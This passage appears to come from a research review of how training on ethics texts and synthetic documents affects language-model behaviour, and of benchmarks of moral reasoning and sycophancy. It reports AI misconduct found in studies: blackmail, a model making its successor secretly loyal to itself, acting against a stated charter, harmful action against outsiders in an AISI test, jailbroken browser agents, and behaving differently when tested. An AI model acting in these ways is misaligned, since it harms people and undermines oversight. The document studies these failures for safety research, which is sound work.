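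Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third replaced the explanations with many detailed sub-rules of about the same total length. Both longer specs led to better conduct than the bare rules. The longer specs differed more in how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

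Practice in moral argument could make a model better at finding excuses, but telling it the purpose of a rule seems to make excuses less common. This may be because a rule without a stated purpose leaves unclear which cases it covers. A model that knows why it must not leak private data has less room to decide that a particular leak doesn't count. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that giving reasons for a model's rules made little difference, but the reason it tested was America's national interest rather than a moral one.

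### Stories about AI in pretraining

The experiments described so far added documents after pretraining. Tice and colleagues instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, and varied the training text's portrayal of AI. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

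The test consisted of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the training text reduced the rate to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%.

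Many of the documents described situations from the test itself, so some of the improvement could have come from training on those situations. But Tice and colleagues also held back a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, that none of the documents were written for. The documents about good behaviour reduced bad choices on those questions from 40% to 6%, while the documents about bad behaviour had no effect.

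Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

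Models of this size can choose between two written options, but they can't do the much harder test of running a company's email. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat the result with a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers used 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents in midtraining, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. They left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents.

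On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the documents about good AIs and those about bad AIs had similar effects, and models trained on either kind behaved at least as well as the untreated model. The three models did not differ on average on tasks that involved taking actions. The documents about good AIs helped more on a blackmail test, but those about bad AIs helped more on a test of concern for human well-being.

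OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document improved behaviour by making AI alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of what the AIs in them did. If so, a balanced ethics literature could still make a model more alert to moral questions, because a paper that attacks the duty to keep promises draws as much attention to the duty as a paper that defends it. The evidence for this is thin, since the improvement did not extend to tasks in which the model took actions.

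### When later training overrides the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the method under harder conditions in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter gives each voyage to a qualified crew that has had less work that year, and does not mention cost. The alternative is to hire the cheapest crew.

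The researchers trained a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. When price and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That rate fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the assistant chose the cheap crew against the charter.

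The formula for the cheese example makes this less surprising. Suppose the documents make it a million times more likely that the model is a charter-follower than a profit-seeker, and that a profit-seeker would pick the cheap crew 95% of the time and a charter-follower only 5%. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds of the profit-seeker by 19, so five examples multiply them by about 2.5 million and make the profit-seeker more likely. The thousands of examples that fit both motives don't change the odds. Training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, since the model still sometimes followed the charter after 164 conflicting examples, but documents evidently set a starting point that a few clear demonstrations can overturn.

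In conversation, the model trained on the conflicting examples still discussed and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word while narrowing its options, then hired the cheapest crew. The American ethicists who condemned eating meat but had it for dinner similarly acted against the values they stated.

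Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn a clause of the charter from documents alone, without fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, and the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never been trained on the charter. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying the two clauses with general descriptions. Ethics articles are mostly argument and description, and seldom show anyone applying a principle in everyday work.

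The setting is artificial, most of the results come from single training runs, and Baines and colleagues expect leading companies to have better methods than theirs. Still, other experiments have found similar problems. One team trained a 120-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents about Anthropic's constitution during midtraining. It blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a comparison model, and most of that reduction remained after later fine-tuning. But adding a passage of explicit deliberation to the documents made little lasting difference. Baines and colleagues note that the benefits were also weaker after fine-tuning when models had to resist active pressure or deal with a conflict.

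Compassion for animals faded even faster. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that favoured animal welfare and another on questions and answers with a similar message. They then asked both copies 26 questions about situations that affect animals, and a separate model graded the answers.

| Unrelated training afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
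|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 40% |
| 2,500 examples | 48% | 42% |
| 5,000 examples | 52% | 52% |

The copy trained on documents also had about 27 times as many tokens on the subject in its training data, so its early lead may have had little to do with format. That lead disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, a tiny number by industry standards. None of those examples contained arguments against compassion, so a value can evidently fade simply because later training is about something else.

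Tice and colleagues found that their documents had lasting effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the difference may come from the order of training, because Tice and colleagues started from base models, while this experiment started from a finished assistant. If so, ethics papers would be more likely to have a lasting influence in midtraining than in a late round of fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that midtraining Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's good traits improved most measures of conduct, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning. But early versions of the model could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, and the team spent weeks on attempts that failed or damaged the model's other abilities. Training on the ethics literature may likewise produce a model that can explain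 a virtue but doesn't reliably act on it, so testing its explanations isn't enough.

### How the ethics literature differs from these texts

The models in these experiments had almost certainly already trained on a lot of moral philosophy. By the rough estimate for Olmo 3, philosophy could supply about 3.5 billion tokens of a large pretraining mix, more than ten times the size of Anthropic's 300-million-token collection. The lightly trained Claude model blackmailed people 65% of the time. Any philosophy in its pretraining data wasn't enough to prevent this, though the model might have blackmailed people even more often without it.

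The later documents had the advantage of appearing close together near the end of training. They also argued for one view. Kutasov and colleagues asked for a variety of tones, including some documents that were neutral about the constitution or critical of it. But Claude then rewrote each document to bring it closer to the constitution, and a final filter removed any that still didn't match it well enough. Almost the opposite happens in academic philosophy, where a referee who thinks an article is too one-sided will ask the author to take the objections more seriously.

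Presenting opposing views at length may weaken the effect of training on documents that explain values. In Google DeepMind's early documents, a character often criticised something Gemini had done and then came to see that it was right. The team thought this pattern gave a mixed signal and began to exclude it, though they didn't test its effect separately. Philosophy articles follow a similar pattern when they present an objection at length and then answer it. Baines and colleagues also cite research in which models learned imperfectly from documents that contained negations. This is a problem for moral philosophy, which is full of sentences such as "it does not follow that we may break our promises".

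The drawback of one-sided text is that it works whichever side it takes. Li and colleagues could give a model pro-American values as easily as a preference for affordable things, and Baines and colleagues could train it to seek profit as easily as to follow the charter. A model trained this way has good values only if the spec's writers did. Academic debate offers some protection against their mistakes because it includes objections, but on present evidence it probably influences behaviour less.

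The subject of the text also matters. Most of the documents describe an AI, often one with the same name as the model in training, so it is fairly clear whom they describe. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested the effect of mentioning AI with two sets of documents about animal welfare. One set claimed that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for other creatures, while the other praised concern for animals without mentioning AI. The documents that mentioned AI made the model noticeably more compassionate. Neither set resembled moral philosophy. Both avoided saying that anyone ought to care about animals, and instead described successful institutions finding that concern for animal welfare produced better results.

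The advice conversations in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment are an important exception. Human users faced the dilemmas in them, yet training on these conversations changed what the model did when its own replacement was at stake. Text about human choices can therefore affect an AI's conduct. It seems to have helped that the assistant gave the advice, so each answer was also an example of the assistant's character. A philosopher's article about the same dilemma would lack that connection to the assistant.

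Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and tries to explain the rules it does set. By good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with the practical wisdom to apply it in real situations. In a passage quoted by the news report *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness*, Anthropic is "less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing" than in its "ethical practice", meaning knowing how to be ethical in a specific context.

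The constitution still draws on philosophy. Its combination of care and practical wisdom is close to Aristotle's account of virtue, and *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, treats virtue ethics as central to the document. Philosophers may have more influence on Claude through the people who write its constitution than through the articles in its pretraining data. That influence would also be easier to trace, because anyone can read the constitution and see which ideas it includes.

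Much of what they kept is common ground. Askell acknowledged to Axios that people disagree about ethics, but argued that there is "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures". The examples in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* are that people dislike being manipulated, like being respected, and want others to look out for them without being paternalistic. A developer who wanted more from moral philosophers than this common ground could ask them to write the advice on users' dilemmas, then compare a model trained on their answers with one trained on Claude's.

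## Tests of moral argument, steadiness and conduct in current models

A developer comparing a model trained on philosophers' advice with one trained on Claude's would need a way to tell which had turned out better. Researchers have graded models' moral arguments, checked whether their verdicts stay the same after changes that shouldn't matter, and observed what they do during tasks where nobody has raised a moral question. Almost all of this work tests finished models without controlling how they were trained. It can help to show whether a model has anything beyond fluent argument, but it can seldom show whether philosophers' writing was responsible.

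### Advice that people rate highly

In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), people rated a model's moral advice at least as highly as that of the New York Times's ethicist. The ratings are evidence of how the advice comes across to readers, who can tell whether it is clear, thorough and kind more easily than whether it is right. Post-training also rewards models for answers that people like, so a test based on ratings partly measures what the model was trained to do.

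In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) took 12 moral scenarios from existing datasets and collected responses from six models and from members of the public. Then 590 people compared the responses in pairs, judging separately which was better at identifying the morally important features, weighing them, giving reasons for them, drawing a clear conclusion and spotting missing information.

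No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five questions. The largest advantage was GPT-4o's at identifying features, with a score of β = 0.33. In the statistical model that the researchers used, the probability that a rater prefers the model's response to the human one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)),

which comes to about 58%. That is a fairly small lead, although the researchers had helped the human side by choosing the best of several responses to each scenario.

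For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new scenarios without morally loaded words and mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the public at identifying morally relevant features fell from about 53% to 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did worse than the public. The other three models did not, but one of them was GPT-4o, which the researchers had used to rewrite the scenarios. No model did significantly worse than the public at giving reasons or drawing conclusions, so the weakness seems to be in noticing which facts matter. However, the two experiments used different scenarios and raters, and all six models are now old.

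The second experiment also included responses from professional moral philosophers, and raters did not prefer them to the public's on any question. Philosophers may be no better at this, or the raters may not have recognised better answers. On average, 73% of raters agreed on the winner of a comparison. With about nine raters for each comparison, random choices would produce about 64% agreement, so the raters' shared standard was rather weak. If lay raters can't recognise a philosopher's training, their approval of a model is weak evidence that it has learned the same skills. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced the ratings, and suggest having models rephrase the human responses in a uniform style.

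### Grading against experts' criteria

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades responses against written criteria rather than by general impression. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Some scenarios ask for advice, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Others put an AI in the dilemma, such as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion states something that good reasoning should include or avoid and has a weight from −3 to +3. A separate model judges whether a response meets each criterion.

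Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the reasoning that models write before they answer. Across 14 models, this reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about logical process, that is, explaining how conflicting considerations bear on each other. The researchers attribute the gap to developers' emphasis on preventing harm. The harm criteria may also be easier to meet, because a model can avoid harmful advice by leaving something out but has to write a trade-off down to get credit for explaining it.

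Length raises scores for the same reason. Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same company, and Chiu and colleagues suspect this is because the smaller models spell out more steps. The quality of a model's working was a poor guide to the quality of its final answer. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 after adjusting for length, and with so few models neither figure is clearly different from zero.

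To check the criteria, the researchers had experts write analyses of about 500 words on 30 of the cases. Those meant to be high quality averaged 53%. Strong models typically score between 60% and 75% for their final answers, so by this measure they argue better than the experts, though probably in part because they write more. A second set of experts argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 55%. This suggests the benchmark is fair, but it also means that a model could defend either side of a dilemma and score equally well.

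In a smaller set of 150 scenarios, models had to reason within a particular moral theory. They averaged 66% for Kant's deontology and 65% for classical utilitarianism, but 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which treats morality as a bargain among self-interested people. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the first two may be more common in the academic literature, or that post-training on people's preferences may favour them. Of the benchmark's results, this one is the most likely to reflect philosophers' writing. But the scores don't simply follow philosophers' opinions, since virtue ethics was, by a small margin, the most popular of the three main families of theory in the PhilPapers Survey. Kantians and utilitarians also offer something like a procedure (ask whether everyone could act on your rule, or add up the pleasure and pain), which makes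 it easier to write an answer that meets the scoring criteria.

### Newer models and looser criteria

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the original scores made models look worse than they are. An answer to a dilemma doesn't have to mention every relevant consideration, so a model that omits one may still know about it. They therefore had models write criteria for 100 of the scenarios, as the experts had done, and checked how many of the experts' points each model's list covered.

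| Model | Experts' points in the model's own list | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models can evidently list the considerations that tend to come up in a moral dilemma. But Mistral 7B, a small early model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost as well as GPT-5.4. Either this is very easy to learn, or a long list of general points covers most of what an expert might say. In both cases, the test shows little about how well a model weighs the considerations.

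Zhu and Lazar also objected to the criteria. The experts were supposed to reward only what most good answers would include, but 44% of their criteria were too specific. Some combined several demands, such as requiring a solution to be "suitable and humane". GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 71% to 89%.

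That is good evidence that part of the apparent weakness came from the wording. But the revised test hardly distinguishes between weak and strong models. Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, scored 89.0%, and GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models available when Zhu and Lazar did their work, scored 89.9%. A score of 89% therefore shouldn't be read as near-perfect moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar accept that criteria of this kind can't establish whether a recommendation follows logically from the analysis, or whether a model reached it for the right sort of reasons.

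Zhu and Lazar compared the experts' lists with those of 11 models on 100 cases, chosen because the experts' lists seemed to contain the most points that the models had missed. Even on these cases, points raised only by the models outnumbered points raised only by the experts by more than two to one. A large share of the models' points were about how to reason and present an answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion (816 points, against the experts' 102) or separating facts from assumptions (371 against 55). The experts more often raised general duties (101 against 31) and effects on institutions or society (198 against 135).

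This is roughly what we would expect if models had learned the form of careful argument better than its substance. However, the models also added more points about deception (185 against 23) and respect for dignity (50 against 4), which are matters of substance. The labels came from another model, so small differences between categories may not mean much.

### Why a right verdict proves little

Most research has tested models' moral verdicts rather than their arguments. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' ethical competence. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and three-quarters compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Fewer than half asked for a justification, and none investigated whether the justification had produced the verdict.

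One problem with testing verdicts is that a model can get them right by predicting what people will say. Kilov and colleagues compare this to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. It would reproduce their mistakes, so nobody would call it good at arithmetic. Base models are trained in this kind of imitation because they learn by predicting text.

Reasonable people also disagree about most complicated moral questions, so there is often no correct answer to compare a model with. Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable in the way we expect other people to be. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should have adequate reasons for them. It should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. A Kantian model and a utilitarian model could both pass while disagreeing about particular cases.

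A third difficulty is that the scenarios already pick out most of what is morally relevant. They leave out background detail, use words such as "steal" and "lie", and usually end with a request for a judgement. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. An assistant cleaning up a customer database, by contrast, has to notice for itself that one of the addresses it is about to publish belongs to a woman hiding from a former partner.

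Philosophers' invented cases also come with the relevant facts already picked out, so they give a model little practice at finding them. The results of Kilov and colleagues' second experiment are consistent with this, but any model trained mostly on tidy exam-style questions would produce similar results.

### Stories about bad smells

Steadiness is easier to test than soundness, because a tester can change something that plainly doesn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral questions. The stories were pleasant (a picnic, for example), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). The moral question came "later", to make clear that the two events were separate.

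Some of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, an unpleasant story about a bad smell lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by 30 percentage points compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one lowered the probability by at most nine points in any model. So at least 21 of Llama's 30 points came from adding a story of any kind, which looks more like general confusion than a mood affecting a moral judgement.

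Unpleasantness mattered much more in a different test, in which models judged other people's behaviour. Gemma 3 4B was 53 points more likely to call an act wrong with an unpleasant story than with a neutral one. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it increased the effect in some.

The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-4B, suggests an explanation. The model used the story to predict what the person would probably do next, and its reasoning included a guess that an untidy roommate had left the user in a bad mood. This is a sensible way to predict a story but not to decide what someone ought to do. Shaw and colleagues suggest that pretraining text may contain fairly few examples of people behaving well under adverse conditions, and that it often treats bad experiences as an excuse for behaving badly. If so, the model may be continuing the story as its training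 text would, without considering the moral question separately.

The same explanation could account for some of the results in *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), which asked models to act as a character such as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or none. The prompt also described something good, bad or neutral that the character had previously done on an unrelated occasion, and these past deeds systematically changed the models' choices. A person's record is quite good evidence of what that person will do, so a model that plays Alex faithfully ought to take it into account. The result shows that a model will adopt the morals of the character it is given, but not what it would do when it isn't playing a character.

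Shaw and colleagues mostly tested small models. GPT-4.1, the largest, was consistently less affected by distractors than the others, and it is well behind the models people now use. Together with the earlier finding that emotional wording affects more capable models less, this gives some reason to think that distractors become less of a problem as models improve.

### Changes that might matter

Other changes are more plausibly relevant to the moral question. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on moral dilemmas rewritten to spell out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with people close to the decision-maker. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

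One of their scenarios shows how a shift of this size can reverse a verdict. A gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers put each dilemma to a model 60 times, with three forms of the question, both orders of the two options and ten repetitions of each combination. Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 27 of the 60 answers (45%), so its majority verdict is to refuse. If changing the hostages to "your family" raises the rate by 10 points, to 33 answers (55%), the verdict reverses although only six answers have changed. If the model had started at 10%, the same shift would have taken it to 20% without changing its verdict. The number of reversed verdicts therefore depends heavily on how many cases were close to begin with.

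Whether this is a fault depends on one's moral theory. A strict consequentialist would say that hostages matter equally whoever they are related to. Most people would disagree, as would many deontologists, who think we have special duties to our families. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios and found that their answers shifted in the same direction as the models' answers. The shift was 12 points when the case involved someone close, 11 when it described suffering vividly and 8 when it spelled out the benefits.

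The benefits had the largest effect on most of the models. This may reflect what they learned from academic ethics, since philosophers have taught themselves to distrust vivid description and to ask about consequences. But GPT-4o generated the variations, and it may have written more persuasive ones about benefits.

Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed the rules more often and reacted less to context than older ones did, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models reacted more to it. Greater steadiness isn't always an improvement, because a model that never departs from a rule, whatever is at stake, would also look very steady.

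### How other people's opinions flip a verdict

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish correct challenges to their answers from mistaken ones. It gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from the ETHICS dataset, each with two options. It then repeated the questions with a note that said experts, or most respondents, favoured a particular option but gave no reason.

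In one published example, the model was asked about staying up late to help your boss, and it first gave the answer that the dataset counts as correct. It changed its verdict when it was shown a note that other respondents had chosen the opposite answer. It reasoned that staying up late to help your boss is "commonly accepted in professional settings", which suggested that it was morally acceptable. The note contained nothing about bosses or work. The model had taken the popularity of an answer as evidence that the behaviour was common, and then treated that as a moral reason. Someone who read only the second answer would see an ordinary, slightly weak argument and no sign that the model had been told how others answered.

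Kim and Flanigan's main result is that models followed good and bad advice about equally often on moral questions. When a model's first answer differed from the dataset's and the note pointed to the dataset's answer, the model followed the note 37% of the time on average. The rate was also 37% when the first answer matched the dataset's and the note pointed to the other one. On factual questions, the models were more likely to follow a correct note (40%) than a misleading one (32%).

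The moral half of this comparison is probably unsound. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the dataset only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. If someone had chosen the "correct" answers by tossing a coin, a note against the model's answer would be helpful or misleading by luck, and any model would follow the two kinds equally often, however good its judgement.

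The models probably weren't simply ignorant. At least seven of the nine gave the same answer on about two-thirds of the moral questions, but those shared answers matched the dataset's only 51% of the time. Models from 2020 did much better on the ordinary version of the ETHICS test after training on it. A mistake in converting the questions to two options, or a shared habit such as favouring the first option, could explain these results, so the experiment can't show that models are unable to tell good moral advice from bad.

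Some models change their moral answers easily. When shown the strongest notes, GPT-4o abandoned 13% of the moral answers that had matched the dataset, and GPT-4o mini abandoned 68%. Models abandoned more answers when asked to give a sentence or two of reasoning first, although the instructions told them to ignore "irrelevant social noise". GPT-4o's rate rose to 34%. On a subset of questions with notes about expert opinion, its rate reached 56% when it could reason at any length.

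Kim and Flanigan had a model sort 500 pieces of reasoning from cases in which a model had given in to a misleading note. On moral questions, the misled model worked the note's conclusion into a flawed argument in 82% of cases, as in the example about the boss. In 35% of cases on factual questions and 16% on moral ones, it reached the right conclusion in its reasoning and then gave the other answer. It seems easier to build a passable case for a doubtful moral claim than for a false factual one, which fits Schwitzgebel and Ellis's view that ethics offers unusually good opportunities for rationalisation.

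Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user seems to think, explains most of this without reference to morality. The models also gave up correct factual answers under pressure, at an average rate not far below the moral one, and two of the nine did so more often on facts. In the moral cases, though, the models gave more convincing justifications for giving in. A model that had learned many arguments from philosophers would presumably have more of them available to justify agreeing with a user. All nine models were well behind the most capable ones when the study appeared in June 2026, so the rates shouldn't be taken as current.

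Since philosophers' verdicts are unsteady too, the models' unsteadiness counts against good values more clearly than it counts in favour of fluent argument alone.

### What models say and what they do

Studies from 2024 had already found that models' choices can conflict with their principles. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Nunes and colleagues reported "moral hypocrisy" that year, a gap between the abstract principles that models endorsed and their judgements of concrete cases. Both the principles and the judgements were answers to questions. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing conduct, because its models operated a web browser. Although they had been trained to refuse harmful requests, the models were easy to manipulate in that role.

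Shaw and colleagues cite two more recent studies, by Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) and Li, Shirado and Das (2025), that also found gaps between the values models state and the values their actions imply. Snoswell and colleagues go further and write that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. They suggest that developers could use a model's moral judgement to grade its own actions and train it to act better, because recognising good conduct is easier than producing it.

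In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute examined an incident from one of its security tests that July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken harmful action against people outside the test, though the institute says that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the situation, telling the model that the action would affect a real, unrelated person did not make it act this way less often. But when asked about the action separately, the model often said that it would be harmful.

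The model may not have connected the fact that a real person was involved with the question of right and wrong. Its answer required some understanding of right and wrong, and the institute had told it about the person, though it may not have believed this. Asking whether an action is harmful directs attention to harm, while the task directed the model's attention to something else. The buried facts in Kilov and colleagues' scenarios had a similar effect on weaker models.

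Of the results described here, this one best fits the idea that the model has learned to argue fluently. The model gives a good moral judgement when someone asks for one, and when nobody asks, the goal of the task determines what it does. It is hard to say that such a model has good values, although it may have them in some situations. But the test was unusual, with the model's normal safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, and people with decent values also do things at work that they would condemn if a friend described them.

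Newer Claude models took the harmful action less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore be caution in response to being tested, and it is hard to know how much. The agentic misalignment test has the same problem.

A model's words and actions can also differ simply because it learned them from different examples. The model that Baines and colleagues trained on a charter, for example, kept endorsing the charter in conversation after later training had changed what it did, because nobody had trained it to change what it said. Developers use different data and rewards to train models for conversation and for long technical tasks, so a habit learned in one may not carry over to the other. Philosophers' writing would mostly affect what models say in conversation.

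A model's internal state during a task may also affect its behaviour. Shaw and colleagues cite Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found representations inside a language model that become active in situations associated with particular emotions. Those related to desperation may push a model towards unethical actions. Calm questioning afterwards would not reproduce that state, so an interview could reflect the model's judgement accurately but still mislead researchers about its behaviour.

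### Telling the explanations apart

A model can take the same bad action because it fails to notice the problem, tries to please or argues for whatever is convenient. A tester could distinguish these causes by stopping the model just before a harmful step, asking whether the step is acceptable, and then letting it continue. The tester would need to try a neutral wording of the question, one that hints at approval and one that hints at disapproval.

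| If the model… | Answer to the question | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Had failed to notice the harm | Condemns the step, whatever the hint | Stops |
| Wants to please | Follows the hint | Stops only if the user seems to disapprove |
| Argues fluently without a settled view | Varies with the wording, always with good reasons | Carries on if the task rewards it |

The first result would be the most encouraging, because a developer could fix much of the problem by having models check their plans for moral issues before acting. A model that condemned the step under all three wordings and then took it anyway would be more worrying than any of the three results in the table. Its settled judgement would not affect its conduct, which externalists about moral motivation say is possible. Asking during the task matters, because a model that condemns an action in a separate conversation may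 never have considered whether it was wrong while working.

Few experiments so far have required models to act. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, only two put models in scenarios where their choices affected what happened next. Sixty-six relied on fixed sets of test cases, many of which had been public for so long that they could have ended up in the training data.
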